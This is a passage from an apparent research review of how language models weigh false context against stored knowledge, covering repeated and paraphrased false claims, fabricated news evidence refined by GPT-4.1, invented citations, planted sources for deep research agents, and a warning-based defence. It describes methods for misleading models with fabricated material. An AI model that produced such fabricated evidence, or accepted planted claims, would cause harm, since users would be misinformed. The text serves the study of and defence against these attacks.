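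Many of the switches counted in the 96% were probably corrections, so the figure does not measure how often false context overrides what a model knows. Xie and colleagues also kept questions that the models had answered wrongly, because a wrong answer is stored in the weights too. Before any filtering, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly. In one of the printed examples, the stored answer names the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the counter-passage names the right one, Otto Preminger.

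The researchers also read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its answer. In 34 of them, the cause was an ambiguous passage, a common-sense question or a question that strongly suggested its own answer. One ambiguous passage describes the horror film *The Fly* as a romance but also mentions its science fiction and horror elements. These mentions, like that of the Washington Monument, lead the model back to its stored answer.

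### A passage on each side

Counter-passages were much less effective when the model also read a passage supporting its stored answer. With two counter-passages alone, ChatGPT gave the stored answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. Adding one supporting passage raised these rates to 30.0% and 50.3%, though PaLM2 still gave its stored answer only 15.8% of the time. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT gave the stored answer 43.0% of the time, GPT-4 65.4%, and the other six models between 46% and 58%.

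By Bayes' theorem, the models gave their own knowledge too little weight, if anything, although Xie and colleagues call their behavior confirmation bias. Two equally credible reports that contradict each other should leave a reader's prior odds unchanged, so a reader who already knew the answer should keep it almost every time. ChatGPT kept its original answer less than half the time, as if it had no prior opinion. This may be more reasonable than it sounds, given how many of its stored answers were wrong.

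Some of these averages also hide a strong effect of passage order. Llama2-7B gave the stored answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. PaLM2 also favoured the later passage, whereas ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one and order hardly affected GPT-4.

The same set-up directly compares a bare claim with a developed one. With a full passage on each side, ChatGPT chose the new answer 56.7% of the time. When the experimenters cut the counter-passage down to the bare answer, the rate fell to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference: ChatGPT chose the stored answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% before. For ChatGPT, a claim therefore needed development only if it contradicted what the model had stored. However, the 38-point drop reflects the combined effect of everything the full passage added,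 including length, detail, restatement and any invented evidence.

### Detail or restatement?

The 2026 results from Fouilhé and colleagues confirm the effect on newer models. Replacing the bare false sentence with a coherent, detailed passage raised the context-following rate by a median of 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57. The smallest rises were in GPT-2 models that already gave the false answer about nine times in ten after the bare sentence, so their rates could not rise much. The largest was in the 8-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3, which went from 39% to 97%. After reading the passage, 27 of the 31 models gave the false answer at least 90% of the time. The main exceptions were the three instruction-trained Ministral-3 models, which did so between 71% and 76% of the time.

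These rates combine all six kinds of fact, including some that the smaller models never learned. Missing knowledge is less likely to explain the increases in the larger Qwen3 models, from 49% to 96% for Qwen3-14B and from 48% to 94% for Qwen3-32B.

How much of this could come simply from restating the false answer? The ParaConflict paragraph that makes Beijing the capital of France names the city three times. The counter-passages that Xie and colleagues print vary more:

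| Answer the passage supports | Times it names the answer | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| Otto Preminger produced *The Cardinal* (true) | 1 | Director, star, award nominations, box office |
| Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, shorter version | 2 | Government website, royal palace, museums |
| The same claim, longer version | 3 | The same, with a closing assertion that there is no doubt |
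| Yasunori Mitsuda composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo* | 4 | An interview, a named director, a premiere in Milan in 2019 |

Counting names understates how often the claim is repeated. Four of the five sentences in the longer version say in some form that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the French capital. The longer version also appeals to a government website, which is invented evidence rather than elaboration.

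A fluent passage can also make a poor case. One of the counter-passages argues that selfies are more dangerous than the plague, even though it cites 259 deaths from selfies and 200 million from the plague in the 14th century.

In the Pythia models, repeating the bare sentence about the capital once was alone enough to raise the context-following rate to between 85% and 97%. Much of the effect of a passage that names the false answer three times might therefore come from repetition.

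Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, come closest to separating the two. For each question, they took a model's stored answer, changed it, and had ChatGPT write one plain sentence stating the new answer. One such sentence gives the fourth season of the TV series *Chicago Fire* 15 episodes instead of 23. They lengthened the text to two or three sentences by repeating the sentence, adding paraphrases, or adding details such as the title and date of the first episode. A classifier checked that the detailed text supported the new answer and not the stored one. The model could choose the stored answer, the new answer, or "uncertain".

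The table shows the results on Natural Questions. The first column gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the new answer after one plain sentence. The other columns give the change, in percentage points, when the text had three sentences.

| Model | One plain sentence | Three copies | Plain sentence and two paraphrases | Detailed text only | Plain sentence and two of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
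| GPT-4 | 48.0 | +32.9 | +39.3 | +9.4 | +20.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4 | +31.8 | +36.7 | +11.9 | +24.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 59.9 | +16.2 | +23.4 | +17.1 | +21.8 |
| ChatGPT | 75.2 | −2.4 | +11.6 | +8.5 | +12.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 92.8 | +0.4 | +3.9 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 96.9 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

(The two columns with detail use a slightly smaller set of questions, and the changes are from that set's own starting rates, which are up to four points higher.)

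In all six models, detailed text was less effective than paraphrases at getting the model to accept a false claim. The gap was widest in GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, the two strongest models, where even exact copies of the plain sentence had about three times the effect of detail. Detailed text worked better when it opened with the plain sentence, and in ChatGPT this combination was slightly more effective than paraphrases. On PopQA, most models accepted the plain sentence so often that the styles could differ only slightly, but the ranking was similar for GPT-4. Three sentences of detail raised its acceptance rate from 85% to 90%, while two paraphrases raised it to 98.5%.

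All the styles are fluent, so fluency can't explain these differences. For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 at least, the results suggest that a detailed passage works mainly by repeating the false claim, and that the surrounding detail adds less. Repetition and detail may still work together in a 120-token passage, which is much longer than any in this test.

After one plain sentence, Claude 3.5 gave its stored answer only 2% of the time and chose "uncertain" 42% of the time, so most of its later movement towards the false answer came from questions it had marked "uncertain". The researchers dropped questions for which ChatGPT could not write an acceptable detailed text, and found that models kept their stored answers more often on those questions. A similar check in Xie and colleagues' procedure may have slightly raised the context-following rates they reported.

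On Natural Questions, GPT-4 kept its stored answer 48% of the time after reading one clear, coherent false sentence. This corrects the earlier finding that models readily accept any coherent text. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure things, it kept its stored answer only 13% of the time. Li and colleagues link this to how consistently a model gives the same answer when the question is reworded.

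### Plausible claims and explanations

A developed passage might also succeed by making the claim sound plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) varied plausibility directly. One question asks what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model answers that a boulder from an asteroid impact made them, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity did, and an implausible one is that they date from a dance party. The plausible passages came from existing datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, so not all of them are false. GPT-4o rewrote passages to make the implausible ones.

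The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. As one would expect, plausible contradictions lowered GPT-5.2's score much more than implausible ones. When they told it to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one.

The advantage disappeared in other tasks. When told to answer from the passage alone, the models showed no strong preference for plausible passages over implausible ones. In a third task, the models saw one passage that agreed with their stored answer and another that contradicted it, and a good reply had to report both answers. All six models scored higher when the contradicting passage was implausible. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 66.6 with implausible passages and 59.7 with plausible ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that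 models do not always rely more on more plausible text. The last result supports this less strongly than the others, because models score higher on that task by noticing a disagreement, and an absurd claim may make the disagreement easier to notice.

They also added explanations to the plausible passages of why each passage differed from the model's stored knowledge. For comparison, they repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the explained version. Repetition worked as well as the explanations or better when the task was to answer from the passage, but explanations drew the models away from their stored knowledge more when the task was to answer from that knowledge. An explanation therefore seems to have some effect beyond its length, at least when the model is supposed to answer from what it knows. Unlike the incidental details about palaces and premieres, an explanation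 gives a reason to prefer one answer.

### Passages from real documents

All the passages so far are artificial to some degree, and results differ for text that people wrote for other purposes. Kortukov and colleagues collected questions that models answered wrongly without context, then gave them real documents containing the right answer. In one case, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, when the correct answer in the document was cholera. Across six sets of questions, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. But they did not always switch to the right one. Llama2-7B gave the correct answer 77% of the time on average and a different wrong answer 21% of the time.

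These results cast doubt on the resistance that models seemed to show in tests with substituted passages. They are weaker evidence of how easily a false document would mislead a model, because the documents were true and the models' original answers were wrong. A model's wrong answers may well be easier to change than its correct ones.

Models were again more likely to keep their original answer when it appeared in the text, by between 1 and 11 percentage points. In one example, the model had originally answered Beyoncé, and the document says that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé as a guest. Someone writing a counter-passage from scratch avoids this effect by never mentioning the true answer, but a real article on a disputed point often mentions both answers.

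Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared artificial and real text in one experiment. They paired 1,329 claims, most of them from fact-checking sites, with 5,490 passages, mostly from web searches. People judged whether each passage supported or refuted its claim. About half of the passages did neither clearly, which is rare in artificial sets.

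Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B classified each claim as true, false or undecided, with and without the passage. The score measures how far the probabilities moved in the direction the passage called for, as a share of the distance they could have moved. For example, a rise in the probability of "false" from 40% to 70% after a refuting passage is half the possible increase. The score averages these shifts over the three verdicts and ranges from −1 to 1.

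Both models made less use of real supporting passages than of artificial ones. The artificial material also included counter-passages from Xie and colleagues, now paired with a claim stating the original answer. These passages often moved the models' probabilities towards the claim they were meant to refute, which real refuting passages rarely did. This may be partly because the task changed from answering a question to judging a claim. A passage about Néma supplies the answer to "What is the capital?", but a model asked whether Paris is the capital has to infer from the passage that it is not.

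No single feature of a real passage predicted its influence well. Correlations with length, reading difficulty and overlap with the claim were all small, and Llama 3.1 8B was somewhat less likely to follow long refuting passages than short ones. Passages from fact-checking sites had more influence. Hagström and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the passages' direct style and use of several arguments about the exact claim. Real passages differ in many ways at once, so these correlations don't rule out an effect of detail. But they make it unlikely that detail in real passages has the same large effect as turning a bare claim into a coherent, detailed account has in experiments.

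### The wording of a single sentence

The wording of a claim can matter even when it adds no detail. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (July 2026), Du, Kümpel and colleagues phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, including a plain statement, a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), a rumour, a hedge and a poetic flourish. Their main analysis covers 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

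This test is stricter than most about what counts as stored knowledge. It includes a fact only if the model, with no context, correctly answers both "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?". When given the false sentence, the model counts as following the context only if it reverses both answers.

Six wordings ranked significantly higher than chance across the models: commands, formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals, suppositions and the simplified tone people use with children. Four ranked significantly lower: hedges such as "might be", reports of someone else's belief, questions, and counterfactuals, which say only what would be true if something else were different. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences were.

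Much of this behaviour is reasonable. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" does not assert that London is the capital, so a model that ignores the claim is interpreting the sentence correctly. A model that goes along with "Suppose London is the capital of France" has not necessarily been misled, because the sentence sets up a premise to adopt. The success of the childlike tone is harder to justify.

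Expressing weak certainty made a claim less persuasive, but adding "definitely" did not make it significantly more persuasive, presumably because a plain statement already conveys full confidence. Du and colleagues varied one feature at a time in short sentences built from templates, so their results may not carry over to paragraphs. But the counter-passages in the other experiments mostly use the formal, unhedged prose of an encyclopaedia, and formal language was one of the more persuasive wordings Du and colleagues tested. Some of the apparent effect of detail or coherence in those experiments could therefore come from tone.

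## Fabricated evidence, citations and named sources

Some of the counter-passages that swayed models included apparent evidence, such as the government website in the passage claiming that Néma is the capital of France. Unlike restating the claim, such evidence can justify a change of mind, but early work suggested that language models respond more to restatement.

### References and restatements

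For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and paragraphs from web pages arguing each side. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model agreed with it. The models, all from 2023, were Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5, WizardLM v1.2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant v1.

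To find out what makes a paragraph win, the researchers had Claude Instant edit the "yes" paragraphs. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line that named the question it addressed, or a single sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, was a much smaller edit but raised the win rate substantially. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on a text's relevance to the question and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility.

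The sentence that makes the position obvious nearly restates the claim, so for these models restating the claim worked better than citing references for it. Li and colleagues similarly found that paraphrases of a false sentence moved GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 more than added details did. But the experiment provides little evidence about overriding stored knowledge, because the questions had no settled answer and the models were told to use only the supplied text.

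Wan, Wallace and Klein also asked models to rate how convincing a single paragraph was on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings had little correlation with the paragraphs' win rates. Studies that rely on belief scores therefore call for caution, because a model's rating of a text may not reliably predict how the text will affect its answers.

### Evidence that reads like news

*The Facade of Truth*, the 2026 study by Wan and colleagues that measures belief scores, seems to contradict the earlier result. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn 1,600 news articles into 4,800 false claims, three per article. The easy claims contain plain inaccuracies or exaggerations, the medium ones mix true and false details, and the hard ones follow the article closely but distort it slightly.

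GPT-4.1 then wrote three short pieces of fabricated evidence for each claim. They began as casual social media comments that hinted at the claim. In each of up to five rounds, the model criticized a piece's authenticity and rewrote it to address the criticism. One claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone networks across Latin America for several hours. The first draft was a comment from someone surprised to learn that eclipses affect phones. By the third round, the piece described a programme on Chilean national television in which local astronomers explained the danger.

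The table gives average belief scores on the study's five-point scale. "Refined" means evidence from the third round.

| Model | Easy, no evidence | Easy, first drafts | Easy, refined | Hard, no evidence | Hard, first drafts | Hard, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.42 | 1.67 | 3.13 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.19 | 1.18 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
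| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.20 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.67 | 1.82 | 3.18 | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 1.28 | 1.44 | 3.00 | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 1.38 | 1.55 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

The first drafts of the evidence barely changed any model's belief scores, and on hard claims they slightly lowered GPT-5's. The refined evidence raised every model's scores substantially. GPT-5 also rated the refined evidence as more credible than text from an earlier fabrication method, with averages of 4.10 and 3.27 out of 5, but Wan and colleagues did not measure how the older text affected belief scores.

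The paper's main figure is an average rise of 93%, the mean of the percentage rises for seven models at three levels of difficulty. It corresponds to about 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Percentages are a poor measure here because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's score on easy claims rose by 140%, but the rise would be 879% if the same answers were scored from 0 to 4. Percentages also make the effect look larger on easy claims than on hard ones, where GPT-5's score rose by 102%. But the evidence moved GPT-5 44% of the way from its starting score to full belief on easy claims, and 64% of the way on hard ones.

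If any score above 3 counts as belief, GPT-5 believed about 5% of the hard claims without evidence and 74% with it. For easy claims, the figures were 0.4% and 37%.

### Support, length or repetition

The refined evidence differed from the first drafts in several ways at once. GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep each piece brief, but the average length grew from 23 words to 51 by the third round. The share of pieces that gave a date or time rose from 4% to 44%, and the share that named one of five major news organizations, such as Reuters or the BBC, rose from 1% to 27%.

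Length is unlikely to be the main cause. A single refined piece of about 51 words raised GPT-5's belief score by 85%, while three first drafts totaling about 68 words had almost no effect, so the content must have mattered.

Repetition is harder to rule out. The first drafts only hinted at the claim, while the refined version of the eclipse story states directly that the eclipse could interrupt phone and internet connections. With three such pieces, the model's input contains the claim once on its own and three more times in different words. The refined version is also more modest than the claim it supports, mentioning only possible brief disruptions in parts of Chile and Argentina, which makes it easier to accept. Isolating the effect of the apparent source would have required a version with the refined statement but without the broadcaster and the astronomers. Without that comparison, the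 study shows that well-written evidence is much more effective than badly written evidence, but not that it is more effective than a plain paraphrase of the same length.

### Whether the models knew better

The articles came from LatestEval, a collection of recent texts designed to avoid material that models saw in training, so the models probably did not have stored knowledge of the events. Wan and colleagues did not check whether a model could give the true version of a story without help. For the hard claims it often couldn't have, because the falsehood might be one altered detail in an article it had never read. An easy claim is more likely to conflict with general knowledge. In one false story, for example, X-rays of a portrait reveal that Bonnie Prince Charlie was a woman in disguise.

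The wording of the question could also have produced some of the rise. Each model had to rate its belief based on the evidence provided, even when there was none. A careful reader might well give an unfamiliar claim a low score without evidence and a higher one after seeing three apparent news reports. Two human experts on misinformation, who were discouraged from searching for outside sources, rated about 90% of a sample of the evidence at least 3 out of 5 for credibility. Some of what is counted as failure in the study is therefore correct Bayesian updating for a reader who can't detect the forgery.

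A smaller test used real misinformation that the models were more likely to have learned was false, because much of it had circulated for years. The researchers took 250 pieces from 16 existing collections, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 could identify as false, and fabricated evidence for them in the same way. GPT-5's average score rose from 1.65 to 3.02 after three rounds of refinement, and Qwen-turbo's from 1.41 to 3.12. However, only GPT-4.1 was tested on whether it could identify the claims as false.

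The evidence sometimes changed the models' advice as well as their belief scores. For 800 of the news claims, the researchers wrote a practical question that a reader might ask, and compared each model's answers before and after it saw the evidence. GPT-5's advice changed in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6%. These rates don't apply to the claims in general, because the researchers chose cases in which the evidence had already misled GPT-5. They also included each model's explanation of its belief score in the prompt, which probably made its advice more consistent with that score.

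Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more susceptible to refined evidence. With that evidence, its scores were on average 23% higher with reasoning on than with it off, although they were slightly lower when there was no evidence. But in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, reasoning made models harder to persuade of a wrong answer to an exam question. The results may differ because a model can work through an exam question and find the error in an argument, but has little except the supplied evidence to reason from when a news story is unfamiliar. This explanation is untested, and the comparison involves only one model.

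### A warning about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a defence called *deceptive intent shielding*. A second model, the analyst, reads the claim and the evidence, explains how the evidence might change public belief, and writes a warning if the evidence implies the claim is true. The system places this warning before the evidence, and the first model then rates the claim as usual.

The warnings lowered belief scores in all four models tested, by an average of 31.8% when GPT-4.1 was the analyst. That is a favourable case, because GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence. The average reduction was about 17% with GPT-5 as the analyst and 11% with Qwen2.5-72B. On hard claims, GPT-4.1's warnings lowered GPT-5's score from 3.91 to 2.81, undoing a little over half of the rise that the evidence had caused.

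The main weakness of this test is that every claim in it was false, so a warning that made models doubt everything would have scored just as well. Genuine evidence also implies that a claim is true, so an analyst following the same instructions could easily attach warnings to accurate reports. In support of the method, the researchers report that GPT-5 recognized the intent of about 99% of the fabricated evidence, but it chose only among direct support, indirect support and neither. Since genuine evidence can also support a claim, this result measures whether a model can tell what evidence is meant to show rather than whether it can detect deceit.

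The paper's example also mixes judging intent with checking facts. According to the warning about the portrait of Bonnie Prince Charlie, no credible scholarship supports the story and the evidence is probably fabricated. This second opinion on whether the claim is true may help when the analyst has more relevant knowledge than the model it protects, but it would presumably help less when neither has information about the story.

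### Citations with nothing behind them

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached citations to about 110,000 statements on general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true and half false. Each citation was either real or invented and gave only an author, a publication and a year. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each statement and judged whether each reply was false.

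Invented citations did not consistently make false claims more persuasive. They reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and increased them by up to 4.6 points in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4 Mini. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper uses two baselines, a model's error rate on all uncited claims and its rate on claims of the same kind, and doesn't make clear which applies here.

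The effect on true claims was more consistent and mostly larger. In every model, an invented citation made errors on true claims more common.

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Increase with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 22.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 19.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 15.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 10.2 points |
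| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 3.8 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 3.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 3.2 points |

In the first three models, suspicion seems a better explanation than deference to authority, which is how Khurana and colleagues describe the effect. A model that distrusts an unfamiliar citation will reject more claims, whether true or false, so it will make fewer errors on false claims and more on true ones. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. Half of the citations came from a different field from the claim, and a general fact with a medical journal as its source may look like a mistake. In some replies, the model may also have objected to the citation rather than the fact, and the judging model then had to decide whether that counted as a false answer.

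A false claim appears to mislead models much less when it comes with a bare citation than when it comes with an account of what a source found. The prestige of the invented source made little difference. The researchers sorted publications into four tiers of prestige, and error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers, with no steady trend in any model. The position of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models.

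Larger differences between sources do have an effect. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of a language model and a research framework, which is software that lets the model search for sources and write up its conclusions. These systems adopted false conclusions from planted sources in 61.0% of cases when the source had high authority and 46.2% when it had low authority. The format of the misleading text mattered more than authority, with rates of 61.0% for text that looked like a research paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) also found that models prefer sources that seem more credible.

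These results limit the 2024 conclusion that scientific style doesn't affect models. Adding a few references to a web page had no effect on Llama 2 or GPT-4, but presenting a whole document as a paper made later systems more likely to accept it. A paper also differs from a post in length, tone and structure, so the label "research paper" may account for only part of the 23.5-point gap.

### Falsehoods that a model knows well

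The evidence in *The Facade of Truth* mostly supported unfamiliar stories. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) used 12 statements about health. Four have been thoroughly refuted by scientists, such as the claims that childhood vaccines cause autism and that 5G signals damage human DNA. Four exaggerate a real effect, and four are broadly reasonable but too absolute. The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o.

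Each model first rated its agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale and explained its rating. It then wrote a claim contradicting its position. The researchers then showed it this counterclaim with a source and a description of evidence, and asked for a new rating. They used four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and four grades of evidence, from an uncontrolled pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomized trial of 8,200. This gives 16 combinations for each statement.

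The paper summarizes the results with a measure called trust elasticity:

$$TE = \frac{d\,(s_1 - s_0)}{a \times e}.$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the ratings before and after the counterclaim, and $a$ and $e$ are the grades of authority and evidence, from 1 to 4. The factor $d$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a move towards the counterclaim is positive. On the clearly false statements, the average was 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.11 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Grok-3 and 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. Qi and Lerman describe all four models as immune to persuasion on these statements.

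Part of this apparent immunity comes from the denominator of the elasticity, which grows with the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model moves two points towards a falsehood whenever the WHO supports it. Its elasticity is 2/4, or 0.5, with the weakest evidence and 2/16, or 0.125, with the strongest, and the average over the four grades is 0.26. A model can therefore have an average near zero and still change its rating noticeably. The paper's appendix reports that, on the clearly false statements, all four models moved further as the source gained authority, and by one to two points when it was the WHO.

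A model that starts at the lowest rating on a seven-point scale can rise by at most six points, so a rise of one to two points is a sixth to a third of the way to full agreement. Refined evidence for the easy news claims moved models 27% to 48% of the way from their starting scores to full belief. The two studies' results therefore differ much less than "near zero" and "93%" suggest. In both studies, the average response to the most obvious falsehoods moved towards belief but usually stayed on the side of disbelief or near the middle.

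Several differences in design could explain the rest of the gap. Training data contains many refutations of the claim that vaccines cause autism, but probably none of a false story about last month's football. Within the news study, refined evidence raised GPT-5's score on easy claims to 2.34 for health and 2.78 for sport. Wan and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training, though better knowledge of medicine would have the same effect. Qi and Lerman also showed each model its earlier rating and reasoning before asking it to reconsider, which would make it more likely to keep that rating. Their evidence was a template sentence with the cause and effect filled in, and they did not revise it to make it more believable.

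A careful reader would also treat the two kinds of evidence differently. Chilean television could plausibly have interviewed astronomers about an eclipse, but a report that the WHO now blames vaccines for autism is more likely to be a forgery than a scientific discovery. Citing the WHO therefore adds less credibility to that claim than it would to an ordinary one.

Models moved further on the exaggerated and absolute statements. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had an average elasticity of 0.73 on the absolute ones. Some of that movement was reasonable, since those statements need qualifying. An authoritative source could also make up for poor evidence. When the evidence was of one of the two weaker grades, GPT-4o moved further for the professor or the WHO than for the Reddit user or the dietitian on 10 of the 12 statements.

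### Recognizing a reliable source and relying on it

A model may fail to use a source's reliability because it doesn't identify the better source, or because it does but answers without using that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *What Counts as Evidence?*, which tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In the main test, two sources contradicted each other. Each had made eight earlier reports, and later checks had confirmed seven of one source's and four of the other's. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which report it would accept. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

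If those records reflect the sources' real accuracy and everything else is equal, a model forced to choose should always side with the better source. On a two-way question, a source that is right seven times in eight gives odds of 7 to 1 in favor of its answer, while one that is right half the time gives no information. Swapping the records should therefore change how often the model sides with a given source by 100 percentage points.

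| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All of these models could identify the more reliable source, but only some chose accordingly. The quality of the evidence had a small effect in every model. When the researchers removed part of the information identifying what a photograph, log or recording referred to, choices changed by about 1 to 15 points, and by only 4.8 in GPT-6 Sol. These scenarios are fictional, so they test how a model weighs one report against another rather than against something it already knows.

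The study also includes a length-matched comparison, which the work on fabricated news lacks. The researchers gave three Qwen models extra text before the final choice. An organized list of each source's record and evidence increased the effect of swapping the records by 25 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 17 in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with irrelevant text of the same length. Restating the same facts in prose worked about as well. Adding a rule on how to weigh the evidence increased the effect by a further 39 and 47 points, to about 65 in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, neither the facts nor the rule increased the effect of swapping the records, although the rule made the model's choice depend more on whether reports came from separate observations.

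## Repeating, paraphrasing and multiplying the claim

In the tests by Li and colleagues, two further sentences restating a false claim moved GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 more than two sentences of added detail. But a claim can be repeated for different reasons. If a prompt says twice that London is the capital of Poland, somebody may have pasted the sentence twice, a program may have reworded one article, two people may have posted the same thing, or two people may each have checked. In the log-odds benchmark, copies and rewordings add nothing to the original report, while two separate checks both count in full. Two posts fall in between, depending on whether the posters had separate grounds for the claim.

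### What agreement is worth

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of partly dependent reports exactly. In their invented worlds, a hidden state is either 0 or 1. Two sources each have their own reading of the state and each issue three reports of that reading, sometimes with errors. Each report is right 65% of the time. The dependence, $\delta$, is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At $\delta = 0$ their errors are independent, and at $\delta = 1$ the reports always match, so the second and third are in effect copies of the first.

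| Dependence between reports | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability of the claim, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65.0% |

The last column follows from the likelihood ratio of a single report, 0.65/0.35 or about 1.86, raised to the power in the middle column. With even a modest correlation of 0.3, the second and third reports together add only 0.7 of a report. *Split the Labor* (2026) applies the same principle to pooling the outputs of several sources. Independent sources contribute their full log-evidence, and the method discounts evidence that accumulates within a group of interdependent sources.

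### Exact copies

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the false sentence about a country's capital, with no filler. With one copy, Pythia-2.8B followed the context 29% of the time, the lowest rate among the Pythia models. With two copies, every Pythia model followed it between 85% and 97% of the time, so the second copy raised Pythia-2.8B's rate by at least 56 percentage points. Under the benchmark, the second copy should have no effect. Four or eight copies made little further difference.

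It would be a mistake to read this as growing conviction.

Pythia models only continue text, and a sentence that has already appeared twice in a text is quite likely to appear again, so a model can reproduce "London" without treating the claim as better supported. Repeating the denial ("is not London") would help to separate copying from persuasion, but Fouilhé and colleagues repeated only the plain claim. The levelling-off has a parallel in chat models, where Zhao and colleagues found in a persuasion experiment that adding one statement of the conclusion worked about as well as adding ten.

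### Paraphrases against separate documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared rewordings of one document with distinct documents. The study's dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. GPT-4o wrote the questions. To collect the documents, Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements, searched Google for both, and kept the paragraph of each page that best matched the question.

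For a random subset of 200 questions, Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents and then showed the model up to ten documents arguing for the opposite answer. These were either distinct pages or another model's paraphrases of a single page.

| Model | Flip rate, distinct pages | Flip rate, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct pages | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
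| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

(The last two columns are averages over the questions on which the model did change its answer.)

When a model was given only one or two documents, distinct pages reversed more answers than paraphrases did, but paraphrases overtook them in all four models as the number of documents grew. The benchmark gives the opposite ranking, because under it ten paraphrases count as one document and ten distinct pages count as anything up to ten.

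I don't think the experiment establishes a preference for repetition as firmly as the table suggests.

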